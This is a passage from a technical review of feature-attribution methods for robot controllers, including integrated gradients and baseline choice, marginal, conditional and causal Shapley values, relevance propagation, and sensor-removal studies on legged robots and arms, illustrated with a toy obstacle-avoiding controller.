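| Average of the toy log (d = 1.155, b = −0.07) | −0.07 | +1.0 | +0.27 | 1.27 |
| Each of the ten logged states in turn, scores averaged | 0.22 on average | +0.71 | +0.27 | 0.98 |

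The last row uses expected gradients, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes as a way to depend less on any one baseline. Its distance score is lower than in the row above because the obstacle already makes the robot swerve in five of the ten logged states, but is too far away to matter in the average state.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. The choice of baseline matters even for images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 images, and the method scored 0.16 on a standard quality measure with an all-zero baseline and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the original image.

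For robots, a zero input often has a specific meaning. In a lidar reading it means contact, so a better baseline sets every direction to the sensor's maximum range. De Heuvel and colleagues use a range of 6 m. With this baseline, the integrated gradient can have the opposite sign from the ordinary gradient. If an obstacle ahead slows the robot, the gradient of speed with respect to the obstacle's distance is positive, but the integrated gradient is negative because the distance is below its baseline.

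A joint angle of zero is just another pose, and some legged robots may never take it. The standing pose is easier to interpret as a baseline. In *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026), for example, the controller for a legged robot outputs offsets from a nominal set of joint positions. If that set is the standing pose, a baseline of standing still should give outputs close to zero, which is what Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for a baseline.

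Many legged robots also receive the direction of gravity as a vector of length 1. An all-zero vector has no direction, so it matches no orientation of the body. The baseline could instead be an upright robot, (0, 0, −1), but the straight line from there to a robot lying on its back, (0, 0, 1), passes through the all-zero vector halfway. Training never included such inputs, so the controller's gradients there could be arbitrary. Rotating the vector from one orientation to the other would avoid this, and the scores would still sum to the difference between the controller's outputs at the two orientations, but the individual scores would depend on the direction of rotation.

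An input that equals its baseline always gets a score of zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) explains why by splitting each score into two factors that are multiplied together, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. When the robot is level and the baseline is upright, the gravity vector gets no credit, even if a slight tilt would change all twelve leg commands.

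Developers often rescale inputs before training by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero then represents the average state (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*). This is a more sensible baseline than raw zeros, but the average state may be impossible. For example, if a robot passes obstacles equally often on both sides, its average state has an obstacle at medium distance on each side, which it may never have encountered.

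### Controllers with several outputs

Each attribution explains a single output, so a controller with 48 inputs and twelve outputs has twelve sets of 48 scores at every time step. Researchers usually combine these sets.

Suppose the toy robot has two wheels, with the right one running at 0.5 + w/2 and the left one at 0.5 − w/2. In the worked state, with the clear-path baseline, distance gets +0.5 for the right wheel and −0.5 for the left. By linearity, the analyst can add or subtract these scores:

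- The sum is 0, because the obstacle does not change the robot's average forward speed.
- The difference, right minus left, is +1.0, because the obstacle turns the robot left.
- The sum of the absolute values is 1.0, which means that distance matters but not in which direction.

*Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the last option to rank a four-legged robot's sensors, with an all-zero baseline and 25 points. De Heuvel and colleagues explained only the forward speed, not the turn rate. For robot arms, *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (Kim and Choi, 2023) weighted each motor's scores by how far that motor moves the hand per unit of torque. This weighting seems the most meaningful of the three approaches for someone who wants to know why the hand moved, but it requires a model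 of the arm.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. The method starts with all inputs unknown, reveals them one at a time, and credits each one with the change in output when it is revealed. It then averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

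Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that does not include i, and v(S) is the controller's average output when only the inputs in S are known.

If "unknown" means set to the clear-path baseline, revealing the sensors one at a time in the worked state gives the same scores as integrated gradients. Revealing distance first raises w from 0 to 1.0, and revealing bearing then raises it to 1.2. Revealing bearing first raises w from 0 to 0.2, and distance then raises it to 1.2. Distance gets 1.0 and bearing gets 0.2 in either order because the controller adds its two terms.

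Integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation can divide credit differently when inputs interact. Suppose a robot drives at the lower of two speed limits, one for nearby obstacles (1 m/s) and one for the type of floor (3 m/s), and the baseline for both is zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to these values, the obstacle limit is always lower, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. In the Shapley calculation, whichever limit is revealed second raises the speed from 0 to 1 m/s, so each gets half the credit when averaged over both orders. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

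Shapley values require only black-box access, so they also work for controllers without gradients, such as decision trees. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation because it covers every possible set of inputs. Eight inputs have 256 sets, and the Go1's 48 inputs have about 281 trillion. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (Kim, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained planner for a two-legged robot that receives a height map with 4,096 cells. Programs therefore approximate the values from a sample of sets. By contrast, each point in integrated gradients takes one gradient calculation, however many inputs there are.

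Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second neural network to predict the scores for any state, so that most of the computation is done only once. They prove that the best possible version of this network gives exact values, but only for states the controller visits. They also apply Shapley values to the expected future reward. In that version, the robot loses an input in one state only, takes its average action given what it still senses, and then continues as normal. An input can have a large effect on the toy robot's turn rate but almost none on its future reward if the next few steps correct the difference.

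### Correlated sensors

The definition of v(S) doesn't specify how to fill in the unknown inputs. The usual method, called marginal, takes their values from randomly chosen logged states, regardless of the known inputs' values. On the toy log, this method gives distance +0.71 and bearing +0.27, the same as in the last row of the baseline table.

If the robot has a second distance sensor, u, which always agrees with d but which the controller ignores, marginal Shapley values correctly give u a score of 0. But calculating them requires querying the controller with combinations that never occur, such as d = 0.5 and u = 1.9. This is harmless here, but a network that used both sensors would not have been trained on states in which they disagree, and could output anything. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because if the sensors agree at both ends of a straight line, they agree all along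 it. It can still use other impossible inputs, as in the gravity vector example.

Conditional Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs only from states that match the known ones. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it makes knowing u as good as knowing d. If the goal's bearing varies independently of both, the two sensors each get 0.355 of the credit for the obstacle, even though disconnecting u would change nothing. In simulations in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), an unused input likewise got more credit as its correlation with a used one increased. Researchers disagree about which version to use. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) reports the view that marginal values suit explaining the model and conditional values suit exploring relationships in the data. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, rejects conditional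 values altogether because they rest on hidden causal assumptions. On either view, marginal values are better for finding which sensors a controller uses, as long as the analyst checks how the controller behaves on unrealistic inputs.

#### The causal version

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) fill in the unknown inputs with the values they would take if someone set the known inputs to their observed values. Suppose a robot arm's controller outputs twice the hand's distance from an object and ignores the joint angle. The angle is 1 unit above its average and the distance is 0.8 units above its own, so the output is 1.6 above average. In the logs, each extra unit of angle goes with 0.5 extra units of distance.

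| Method | Joint angle | Hand distance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1.6 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Causal, if the joint moves the hand | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Causal, if a third factor drives both | 0 | 1.6 |

In the third row, setting the angle first raises the expected distance by 0.5 and the output by 1.0, and revealing the actual distance adds 0.6. In the other order, the distance gets all 1.6 and the angle gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives the angle 0.5 and the distance 1.1. In the fourth row, setting the angle has no effect on the distance, so the angle gets no credit. The two distance sensors fit the fourth row, because both respond to the obstacle and forcing one reading would not change the other. Conditional values cannot distinguish the two cases, because the logs look the same in both.

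The causal version therefore credits the joint angle for an effect that passes through the arm's mechanics, even though the network does not use that input. It explains the controller and the robot's body together, so an engineer could not use it to decide which sensors to disconnect.

A variant uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects, which would give 1.0 to the joint angle and 0.6 to the distance. Heskes and colleagues warn that this variant is fragile. In a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two independent inputs is 1, each input normally scores ¼ when the output is 1. Declaring that the first input causes the second with a strength of zero changes the scores to 0 and ½.

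Causal Shapley values require someone to specify which inputs affect which others, and they can take considerably more computation than marginal ones. In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) ordered the inputs for a real arm that moves a lever. They put the joint angles first, then the gripper's opening and its distance from the lever, and the lever's angle last. Their software also required them to include the lever's target angle, although nothing else depends on it, and to treat the joint angles as a possible cause of the gripper's opening. Such an order is valid only within one time step, because the controller's command moves the joints in the next.

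### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network. Each unit divides its credit among the units and inputs that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the basic rule, unit j in one layer receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) · Rₖ

where zⱼₖ is the value of unit j times its weight to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the credit of unit k.

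In the worked state, the toy network's output of 1.2 consists of 1.0 from the obstacle unit h₁ and 0.2 from the bearing unit h₂. The value of h₁ is 1 − d = 0.5, with +1 coming from the constant and −0.5 from the distance. Dividing the unit's 1.0 in proportion gives the constant +2.0 and the distance −1.0, while bearing gets +0.2. These scores match those from integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, including the confusing negative sign for distance, except that the constant also gets its own score. Higgs and colleagues explain that in networks of this type the rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, so it implicitly compares the inputs with zero even though the analyst never chose a baseline.

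The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it requires white-box access and a choice of rule for each layer. Some versions give constants no credit. Distance then gets +1.0 in the toy network, which looks better, but these versions violate implementation invariance. For example, the obstacle term can also be written as 2 − 2·max(0, d) + 2·max(0, d − 1), which equals the original term at every possible distance. In a network built this way, ignoring the constant gives +1.5 to distance and −0.3 to bearing. The robot behaves identically, but the goal on its left now appears to push it right.

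Other versions pass credit only through positive contributions. Kim and Choi explain that these rules were designed for image classifiers and cause problems in robots because joint angles and torques can be negative. Positive and negative credit can then cancel inside the network, and the mathematical derivation of the rules no longer holds. To fix this, they flip the sign of each negative input together with its weights, and flip the weights that lead to a negative output. The scores then measure the size of each contribution to a torque but not its direction. This fix would still not work on the toy network. The distance is positive and its only nonzero weight is negative, so the obstacle unit has no positive contribution from an input to pass credit through.

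Higgs and colleagues measured how closely the scores from different attribution methods match on a small network that forecasts a chaotic system with three variables. Inputs times gradients correlated at 0.95 with two versions of relevance propagation, but only at 0.68 with a version that uses a positive-only rule in one layer. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, both with the average state as their baseline, formed a separate group. Plain gradients barely correlated with relevance propagation or with inputs times gradients (−0.08 to 0.02). Ignoring the scores' signs raised these correlations to as much as 0.35, so the methods differed more on the direction of an input's influence than on its size.

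## What have attribution methods found in trained robots?

Researchers have mostly used attribution methods on robots to find out which sensors matter. The most thorough example is the 2023 study by Yu and colleagues, who ranked a four-legged robot's sensors and then trained new controllers to test the ranking.

### Ranking a four-legged robot's sensors

The robot was a simulated Unitree A1, with controllers for balance recovery (standing up after a fall), trotting and bounding. Each controller set target angles for twelve joints 25 times a second. Its inputs included 64 numbers covering nine types of feedback. Joint positions, joint velocities, joint torques and foot positions took twelve numbers each, and foot contact took four. The body's position, linear velocity and angular velocity took three each, as did the direction of gravity.

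Yu and colleagues scored the inputs as follows:

1. At every time step, calculate integrated gradients for each input and each of the twelve outputs, with an all-zero baseline and 25 points.
2. Take the absolute values and add them up over the outputs.
3. Subtract the average score over all inputs and time steps, and replace negative results with zero.
4. Add up each input's scores over the whole motion.
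5. Average the scores within each type of feedback and convert them to percentages.

The third step exaggerates differences between inputs. In the toy controller's ten logged states, with the clear-path baseline, the absolute scores total 2.9 for distance and 2.5 for bearing, or 54% and 46%. Subtracting the average score of 0.27 and removing negative results changes the totals to 1.72 and 0.92, or 65% and 35%. An input that always had a small influence would end up with 0%.

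The fifth step also matters, because some types have more components than others. If joint positions and gravity each scored 20%, the twelve joint positions together would have four times as much credit as the three gravity components.

Joint positions, gravity, linear velocity and angular velocity together received about 80% of the total attribution. Joint positions and gravity stood out for balance recovery. Linear velocity joined them for trotting, and all four stood out for bounding. Each ranking summarises twelve motions or separately trained controllers. The leading input types for trotting and bounding stayed the same on ground with bumps of up to 3 cm and at step frequencies of 1, 2 and 5 Hz.

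Scores also changed during a movement. Gravity mattered most while the fallen robot was turning over, and joint positions mattered most once it was standing. In trotting and bounding, the most important input alternated between joint positions and linear velocity within each stride. The surrogates that Yasui and colleagues fitted to the half-cheetah's gait showed similar shifts.

#### The input left out of the ranking

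The trotting and bounding controllers also received a phase signal, two numbers that act as a clock for the stride. Yu and colleagues excluded it from the ranking because it does not come from a sensor. When included, it received 28% of the credit in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any type of feedback. This would reduce the combined share of the four leading feedback types from 80% to roughly 58% in trotting and 50% in bounding.

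The clock probably also lowers the score for foot contact. Its importance peaks when feet land or lift off, so it already gives the network the rough timing of contact. Yu and colleagues suggest that foot contact might matter more on soft or muddy ground, or if the robot's sensors could adjust the clock.

#### What the scores hide

A faulty version of the toy controller, w = −b + 2·max(0, 1 − d), steers away from its goal but gets the same absolute scores as the correct one. For the A1, a high score for gravity means the body's tilt changes the joint commands, but the commands could correct the tilt or make it worse. The sum over twelve outputs also counts every joint equally, even if two joints' movements cancel out.

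The all-zero baseline may raise joint positions in the ranking. The A1's knees bend between 52.5° and 154.5°, so every knee reading is far from zero, whereas body velocities often pass through zero. This difference affects the ranking even if the network responds equally strongly to both inputs.

### Training again with fewer sensors

To test the ranking, Yu and colleagues trained some new controllers with only the top-ranked inputs for each skill and others with only the five low-ranked types. All trotting and bounding controllers kept the clock input. The table compares the new controllers with ones that had all the inputs.

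| Skill | Top-ranked inputs | Overall performance with these only (%) | Forward speed with the low-ranked types only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance recovery | joint positions, gravity | 94.7 | – |
| Trotting | joint positions, gravity, linear velocity | 99.1 | 11.7 |
| Bounding | joint positions, gravity, linear and angular velocity | 93.7 | 5.9 |

Overall performance is the average of five measures, which for trotting and bounding are speed, heading, body height, body orientation and low torque. A robot that stood still would score well on height, orientation and torque, so forward speed is a better measure of how the controllers with low-ranked inputs performed. These controllers barely moved, and their heading score was 57.3% of the full controllers' in both gaits, on a scale where moving at right angles to the intended direction gets half the maximum score.

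The controllers with only the top-ranked inputs also performed well in conditions absent from training. They achieved 97% to 101% of the full controllers' performance when a 10 kg box hit the robot at 11 m/s, and 96% to 101% on scattered rubble. The inputs chosen for bounding were also enough to learn pacing and galloping gaits.

Balance recovery is an exception. A controller with only the low-ranked inputs recovered about as well as the others, but its training succeeded much less often. The low-ranked inputs may contain much of the same information as the high-ranked ones in another form. For instance, foot positions depend on the joint angles, so a network can partly compute one from the other.

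The comparison also varied the starting poses. The controllers with fewer inputs started each training run from poses that the researchers had chosen for the skill, while the full controllers started from random ones. Good starting poses make learning easier, so they may have made up for some of the missing information. They cannot explain why controllers with the low-ranked inputs failed at trotting and bounding by a wide margin.

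### Does the network use an input, or does the task need it?

An attribution describes one trained network, and that network may rely on an input the task doesn't require. For example, the toy robot with two distance sensors would hit obstacles if d, the one its controller uses, were disconnected. But a new controller trained with only u would work just as well, so the task requires one of the sensors but not d in particular.

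The retraining by Yu and colleagues supports two claims about the task: the top-ranked inputs are sufficient for all three skills, and the low-ranked ones are insufficient for trotting and bounding, at least with this training method. It does not show that each top-ranked input is necessary, because the researchers removed them as a group. It also does not show that the original network used them, because the new networks could have learned different strategies. Testing whether the original network used them would require changing its inputs.

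Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, ran both kinds of test on simulated robots that copy recorded movements. Each controller has two encoders, which are parts of the network that condense the recent movement into a short list of numbers. One uses wavelets, a mathematical tool for describing rhythms that change over time, and the other has no built-in structure. To see which encoder a trained controller relied on, they simulated 1,000 robots at once and shuffled one encoder's output among them at every step, so that each robot received realistic numbers from another robot's movement. The table shows the average error in joint position, in radians.

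| Encoder output shuffled | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2035 | 0.1047 |
| Unstructured | 0.2225 | 0.1087 |
| Wavelet | 0.2036 | 0.1466 |
| Both | 0.2224 | 0.1526 |

The humanoid's controller does not use the wavelet encoder for this purpose, while the four-legged robot's controller depends on it heavily. However, a humanoid controller retrained with only the wavelet encoder had an average error of 0.2209, close to the 0.2151 of controllers with both encoders. The humanoid may need neither encoder very much, because its controller also receives the latest frame of the movement directly. On the four-legged robot, the unstructured encoder alone worked better than the wavelet encoder alone, even though the controller trained with both relied mainly on the wavelet encoder. These results come from one trained controller per robot, and a controller from another training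 run might rely on the encoders differently.

Whether the shuffling test shows information to be helpful or harmful also depends on how performance is measured. Shuffling both encoders made the four-legged robot copy movements less accurately but helped it stay upright, raising the share of runs it completed without a failure from 90% to 99%.

Other recent studies use one test or the other. In *SENSE-STEP* (2026), replacing the motion and ground-force signals of a soft four-legged robot with random noise significantly reduced its walking performance. This suggests that the controller uses those signals, although the noise itself may have caused some of the loss. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) applies the retraining test to outputs. It describes five controllers trained from scratch with one group of commands, such as adjustments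 to foot placement, fixed at a neutral value throughout so that the remaining commands could adapt.

Attribution and retraining gave consistent results for the two-legged robot with a vision-based footstep planner. Kim and colleagues gave one planner both the joint positions and the state of a simplified model that treats the robot as an inverted pendulum. As the terrain became harder, integrated gradients and plain gradients both assigned more importance to the joint positions and less to the pendulum state. With a planner that used the pendulum state but not the joint positions, the robot climbed an average of 6.5 stairs before failing, compared with 10.0 with the planner that had the joint positions. The pendulum model handles changes in height poorly, which would explain both results.

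### Camera images and joint readings in robot arms

Kim and Choi examined controllers that combine a camera image with joint readings. The first layers of the network reduce the image to feature points, which are positions in the image. Later layers combine these points with the joint readings to calculate motor torques. Three of the four tasks used simulated arms, and the fourth used a real Baxter robot, which had to bring a block held in its right hand to its left hand.

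The torque scores combine the two adjustments described in the previous section. Suppose a feature point raises a positive shoulder torque by 2 units and makes a negative elbow torque more negative by 2 units. Without adjustment, the contributions are +2 and −2, which sum to zero. Flipping the sign for the negative torque makes both contributions +2. If the shoulder moves the hand three times as far per unit of torque as the elbow does, weighting the contributions 3 to 1 gives the point a score of 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8.

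The table shows the average division of credit over a run.

| Task | Arm | Image (%) | Joint and hand readings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | simulated, two joints | 20 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg into a hole | simulated, seven joints | 60 | 40 |
| Opening a door | simulated, seven joints | 30 | 70 |
| Reaching the other hand | real Baxter | 35 | 65 |

In all four tasks, the image's share of the attribution was highest at the start, and the share for joint positions grew as the arm moved. When Kim and Choi moved the target during a run, the share for position dropped suddenly while those for the image and velocity rose. The share for position recovered a few steps later. They conclude that the controller first uses the image to determine where to go, then relies on position for the final approach. The response to the moved target is good evidence for the first part, because only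 the image showed the change.

They also conclude that velocity guides the large movements early in a run, because its share of the attribution falls as the hand approaches the target. This conclusion is less certain because all three methods they compared multiply by the input's value, at least implicitly, so a velocity close to zero gets almost no attribution. An arm that slows down near its target would produce the same pattern even if its controller responded to velocity equally strongly throughout. The agreement between the three methods does not rule this out, since they all multiply by the input's value.

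#### High scores for the background

Some of the highest scores went to image points with no obvious connection to the task, such as a spot on top of the desk in the peg task. In the door task, such points scored higher than those on the arm or the door. The robots still completed every task, so Kim and Choi infer that a controller can succeed without attending to the relevant parts of the image.

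The scores alone do not establish that. A feature point that never moves has the same coordinates at every step, so the network can use it as a constant, like the 1 in the toy controller's max(0, 1 − d). A method that compares inputs with zero gives this constant credit even though it carries no information about the scene. Covering that part of the desk, or changing the background, would show whether the arm's movements depend on it in a way that could cause trouble, but Kim and Choi did not report such a test.

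### Two accounts of an arm moving a lever

*Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (Remman and Lekkas, 2021) used Shapley values to explain a controller with 20 inputs that makes a real robot arm move a lever to a chosen angle. Remman and Lekkas used four runs as background data and explained a fifth. The lever's current angle and target angle received the most credit, followed by the gripper's distance from the lever. The joint angles received surprisingly little, although three of the controller's four outputs move those joints. Remman and Lekkas suspected that this was because the method assumes the inputs are independent, whereas the joint angles partly determine the gripper's position.

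In the follow-up, also from 2021, Remman and colleagues reduced the inputs to eight and compared marginal with causal Shapley values at three moments during the real arm's runs:

- While the arm pushed the lever with its gripper closed, the causal version gave more credit to the joint angles, and the marginal version gave more to the distances from the lever. Both ranked the gripper's opening last for moving the joints.
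- As the gripper closed on the lever, the lever's angle received the most credit from the marginal version and the least from the causal one.
- While the arm pulled the lever, the two distances accounted for more than half of the total marginal credit for three of the four outputs. The causal version again favoured the joint angles.

Remman and colleagues prefer the causal version because it agrees better with the human intuition that a controller that moves joints should need their positions. But the causal order they supplied was bound to shift some credit from the distances to the joints. A drawback of this order is that the lever's angle scored low, although the lever's position is clearly relevant to grasping it. They call the low score curious and attribute it to the lever's place at the end of the order.

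The low marginal scores for the joints may be correct. The distances locate the gripper relative to the lever, so the network could rely on them and make little use of the joint angles. Feeding the network altered joint angles while leaving the distances unchanged would have tested this directly.

### Removing signals while pushing the robot

In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) altered the inputs and internal units of a trained controller. They simulated an ANYmal, a four-legged robot, controlled by a network with a recurrent layer of 128 units that carry information from one time step to the next. While the robot walked at 2 m/s, they pushed it sideways for 80 milliseconds with a force of 3.5 times its body weight.

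The robot almost always recovered when the push came just as its left front and right hind feet landed. It did so by swinging its right hind leg far out to the side. Across all moments in the stride, it recovered only 54% of the time, so the results below apply to a favourable moment.

To explain the hip movement, Rush and colleagues multiplied each input by the gradient of the hip's torque with respect to that input. The body's sideways velocity drove the first part of the response, and its roll angle contributed later. This method implicitly compares each input with zero, which is sensible for these two because a robot walking straight ahead has little sideways velocity or roll. The researchers then held individual signals at a neutral value, first during normal walking and then during a push.

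| Signal removed | Effect on normal walking | Recovery after a push (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| Sideways velocity | more sideways slipping | 0 |
| Roll rate | none visible | 12 |
| Roll angle | none visible | 55 |
| Vertical velocity | none visible | 75 |
| Forward velocity | robot walks faster | 78 |
| Pitch angle | none visible | 98 |
| Pitch rate | none visible | 99 |

Removing either of the signals the gradients had identified reduced recovery, and the robot always fell without the sideways velocity signal. Without roll rate, the robot walked normally but rarely recovered from a push, so a ranking of sensors averaged over ordinary walking could miss one that prevents falls.

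The forward velocity result shows an effect of the closed loop. With the signal held at zero, the network kept receiving the reading of a stationary robot, and it drove the robot faster and faster until it fell. An attribution for a single time step could show that a low reading increases the leg torques, but not that the error would grow with every stride.

#### From sensors to units in the network

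The same gradients can be used to estimate the contribution of units inside the network. Rush and colleagues picked the four outputs of the recurrent layer whose contribution to the hip torque changed most during a push. Holding these four at their average values reduced the recovery rate from 100% to 42%.

Gradients were much less useful for the layer's memory cells, which store information for later steps. Removing the cells with the highest scores did not lower recovery much more than removing cells at random. Rush and colleagues therefore ran batches of 400 trials, removing a random set of eight cells in each trial of the first batch and eight more in each later batch, until all 128 were gone. They compared how often the robot recovered with and without each cell.

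Seven cells stood out, and removing only them reduced recovery to 3%. In the earlier experiments, recovery fell that far only after nearly all 128 cells were removed. The gradients had identified only two of the seven. One likely reason is that they measured effects on a single hip motor, while staying upright takes all four legs. A memory cell can also affect the robot several time steps later, which a gradient calculated for one time step leaves out.

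During normal walking, the robot could still walk with every recurrent unit held at its average, but at 1.6 m/s instead of 2 m/s. The network uses its memory for walking but can walk without it, whereas recovery from this particular push depends on a few specific cells. All of these experiments used one controller in simulation, and if it were trained again from different starting weights, other cells would probably do the same job.

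## What does each method say about the same controller?

A rule gives the conditions under which a controller takes an action. An attribution divides the difference between one command and a reference command among the inputs. For the same state, the two can appear to contradict each other even when both are correct.

### One state, several correct explanations

Suppose the toy robot's obstacle is at d = 1.5 and its goal is slightly to the left, at b = 0.2. The obstacle is too far away to matter, so w = 0.2. A suitable rule is "no obstacle is near, so head for the goal". This matches the linear model tree's leaf for obstacles beyond 1 m, which sets w = b.

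With the clear-path baseline (d = 2, b = 0), integrated gradients gives distance a score of 0 because the gradient is zero everywhere between 2 m and 1.5 m. Bearing gets 0.2. With the all-zero baseline, distance increases from 0 to 1.5 m. The gradient with respect to distance is −2 for the first two thirds of the line and 0 for the rest, so it averages −4/3 and distance gets 1.5 × −4/3 = −2.0. Bearing again gets 0.2.

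| Explanation | Role of distance | Role of bearing | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | condition: no obstacle near | sets the direction | When does the robot steer like this? |
| Clear-path baseline | 0 | +0.2 | Why does it turn at all, when it would drive straight with a clear path and the goal ahead? |
| All-zero baseline | −2.0 | +0.2 | Why does it turn so much less than it would if it were touching an obstacle? |

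All three explanations are correct, because an obstacle beyond 1 m has no effect on the turn rate. The rule includes this as a condition. The first score is 0 because moving the obstacle from 2 m to 1.5 m changes nothing. The second is −2.0 because moving it from 0 to 1.5 m removes a swerve of 2.0. But someone who sees only the first score might conclude that the controller ignores its distance sensor.

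Rules learned from a log also compare states, because they must separate some logged states from others. Attribution makes a similar comparison when the ten logged states are the baselines, and it then gives distance −0.29 and bearing +0.27. The robot turns left less than in a typical logged state because no obstacle is near, which agrees with the rule.

The explanations differ more when the obstacle is at 0.98 m. As at 0.95 m, the sentence extracted from the toy log wrongly implies a left turn, although w is only 0.24. The clear-path score for distance rises from 0 to just 0.04, which describes the change much better. But the score of 0 at 1.5 m does not show that the robot starts to swerve at 1 m. An analyst could find that threshold by calculating the score at many distances, because it stays at 0 down to 1 m and then rises by 0.2 for every 10 cm closer.

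Neither explanation directly shows what would have to change for the robot to turn left. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) uses linear model trees to find such changes for two robotic applications. For the toy robot at d = 1.5 and b = 0.2, either the goal's bearing would have to exceed 0.3 or the obstacle would have to come closer than 0.95 m.

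In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) calculated Shapley values for three controllers of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. One was an extreme case, taking the same action throughout its recorded games. Its Shapley values were negligible because no input made any difference to its action. With a template, the answer to "When does the controller take this action?" would be "always".

### Practical differences

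| | Rule templates | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | logged states and actions | gradients, from white-box access or extra queries |
| Scope | every state that meets a condition | one output in one state |
| Human choices | predicates, thresholds, action labels | baseline, output to explain |
| Continuous outputs | need labels such as "left" | work directly, one output at a time |
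| High-dimensional inputs | need predicates; possible conditions grow exponentially | one gradient calculation per point covers all inputs, but thousands of scores are hard to read |
| Checks | fidelity and coverage on new states; running the rules as a controller | scores must add up to the change in output; changing inputs tests what they imply |
| Typical errors | naming a correlated input; failing near thresholds or outside the log | misleading baseline; unrealistic inputs along the path; hidden interactions |

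Two other popular attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, work without gradients, as *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* notes. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME samples states near the one being explained, queries the controller and fits a linear formula whose coefficients are the scores.

LIME requires choosing how widely to sample instead of choosing a baseline. At d = 1.5, samples within 0.3 m all lie beyond the toy controller's threshold, so distance gets a coefficient of zero. Samples within 1 m would include some where the controller swerves, giving distance a negative coefficient.

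A score averaged over many states can hide how an input affects the controller. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) points out that its decision trees can show effects that reverse direction as an input rises, which relative influence scores cannot. If a robot stopped to inspect objects only between 1 m and 2 m away, a tree could show both limits, but a single importance score for distance could not.

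Rules are easier to refute than attributions because they make predictions about states outside the log. One left turn with no obstacle near and the goal straight ahead would contradict the toy robot's rule. The completeness check for attributions mainly tests the arithmetic. An analyst can also set one input to its baseline value and see whether the output changes by the size of that input's score. In the toy state, changing the obstacle distance from 1.5 m to 0 raises w from 0.2 to 2.2, which matches the score of −2.0.

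This match depends on the controller adding its two terms. In the earlier example of a robot that drives at the lower of two speed limits, the floor's limit of 3 m/s had an attribution score of zero, even though setting that limit to its baseline of 0 m/s would stop the robot. Both the score and the test result are correct, but they measure different things.

Surrogates can also be unstable, giving different reasons for the same action, as the two fighting-game trees did. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) found that instability limits the use of imitation trees to explain an opaque policy.

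### The nearest studies to a direct test

No published study appears to have tested rule templates against integrated gradients on the same robot. The closest is *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, 2021), which applies Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model), LIME and linear model trees to one ship-docking controller and discusses how well each method suits it. Only the trees contain anything like rules, since the path to each leaf is a list of conditions.

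In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel (2026) reports that a system for a simulated warehouse robot linked 98.6% of the factors behind its decisions to sensor evidence, compared with 25–30% for LIME and 30–35% for SHAP. The comparison is indirect because Temel estimated the LIME and SHAP figures from what the methods are designed to do, without running them. Temel's system also records its reasons as it makes each decision, so it does not explain an existing controller after training.

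### The Explainable Control Framework

In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) produce scores and rules from the same kind of surrogate. They explain a neural controller that steers a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, around three obstacles to a target. The controller, trained by reinforcement learning, outputs a speed for each wheel. Its 14 inputs are the robot's position, heading and wheel speeds, and the positions of the target and obstacles.

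The surrogate is a set of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. Each rule has its own linear formula, and the surrogate averages the formulas, weighting each by how true its condition is. For the toy controller, one rule could be "near: w = b − 2d + 2" and another "far: w = b". If 0.9 m counts as 30% near and 70% far, the surrogate outputs b + 0.06, whereas the controller outputs b + 0.2. Averaging makes the transition between rules smooth but blurs the controller's threshold at 1 m.

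The procedure for the Turtlebot has five steps:

1. Convert the 14 inputs into four quantities that are easier to understand: the distance and angle to the target, and the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle. An angle is low when the object is ahead and high when it is further behind.
2. Divide the robot's run into phases and sample states from each phase that involves avoiding an obstacle.
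3. Fit a fuzzy surrogate that predicts how sharply the robot turns, measured as the absolute difference between the two wheel commands.
4. Average each quantity's coefficients, weighted by how strongly each rule applies. The result is the quantity's salience.
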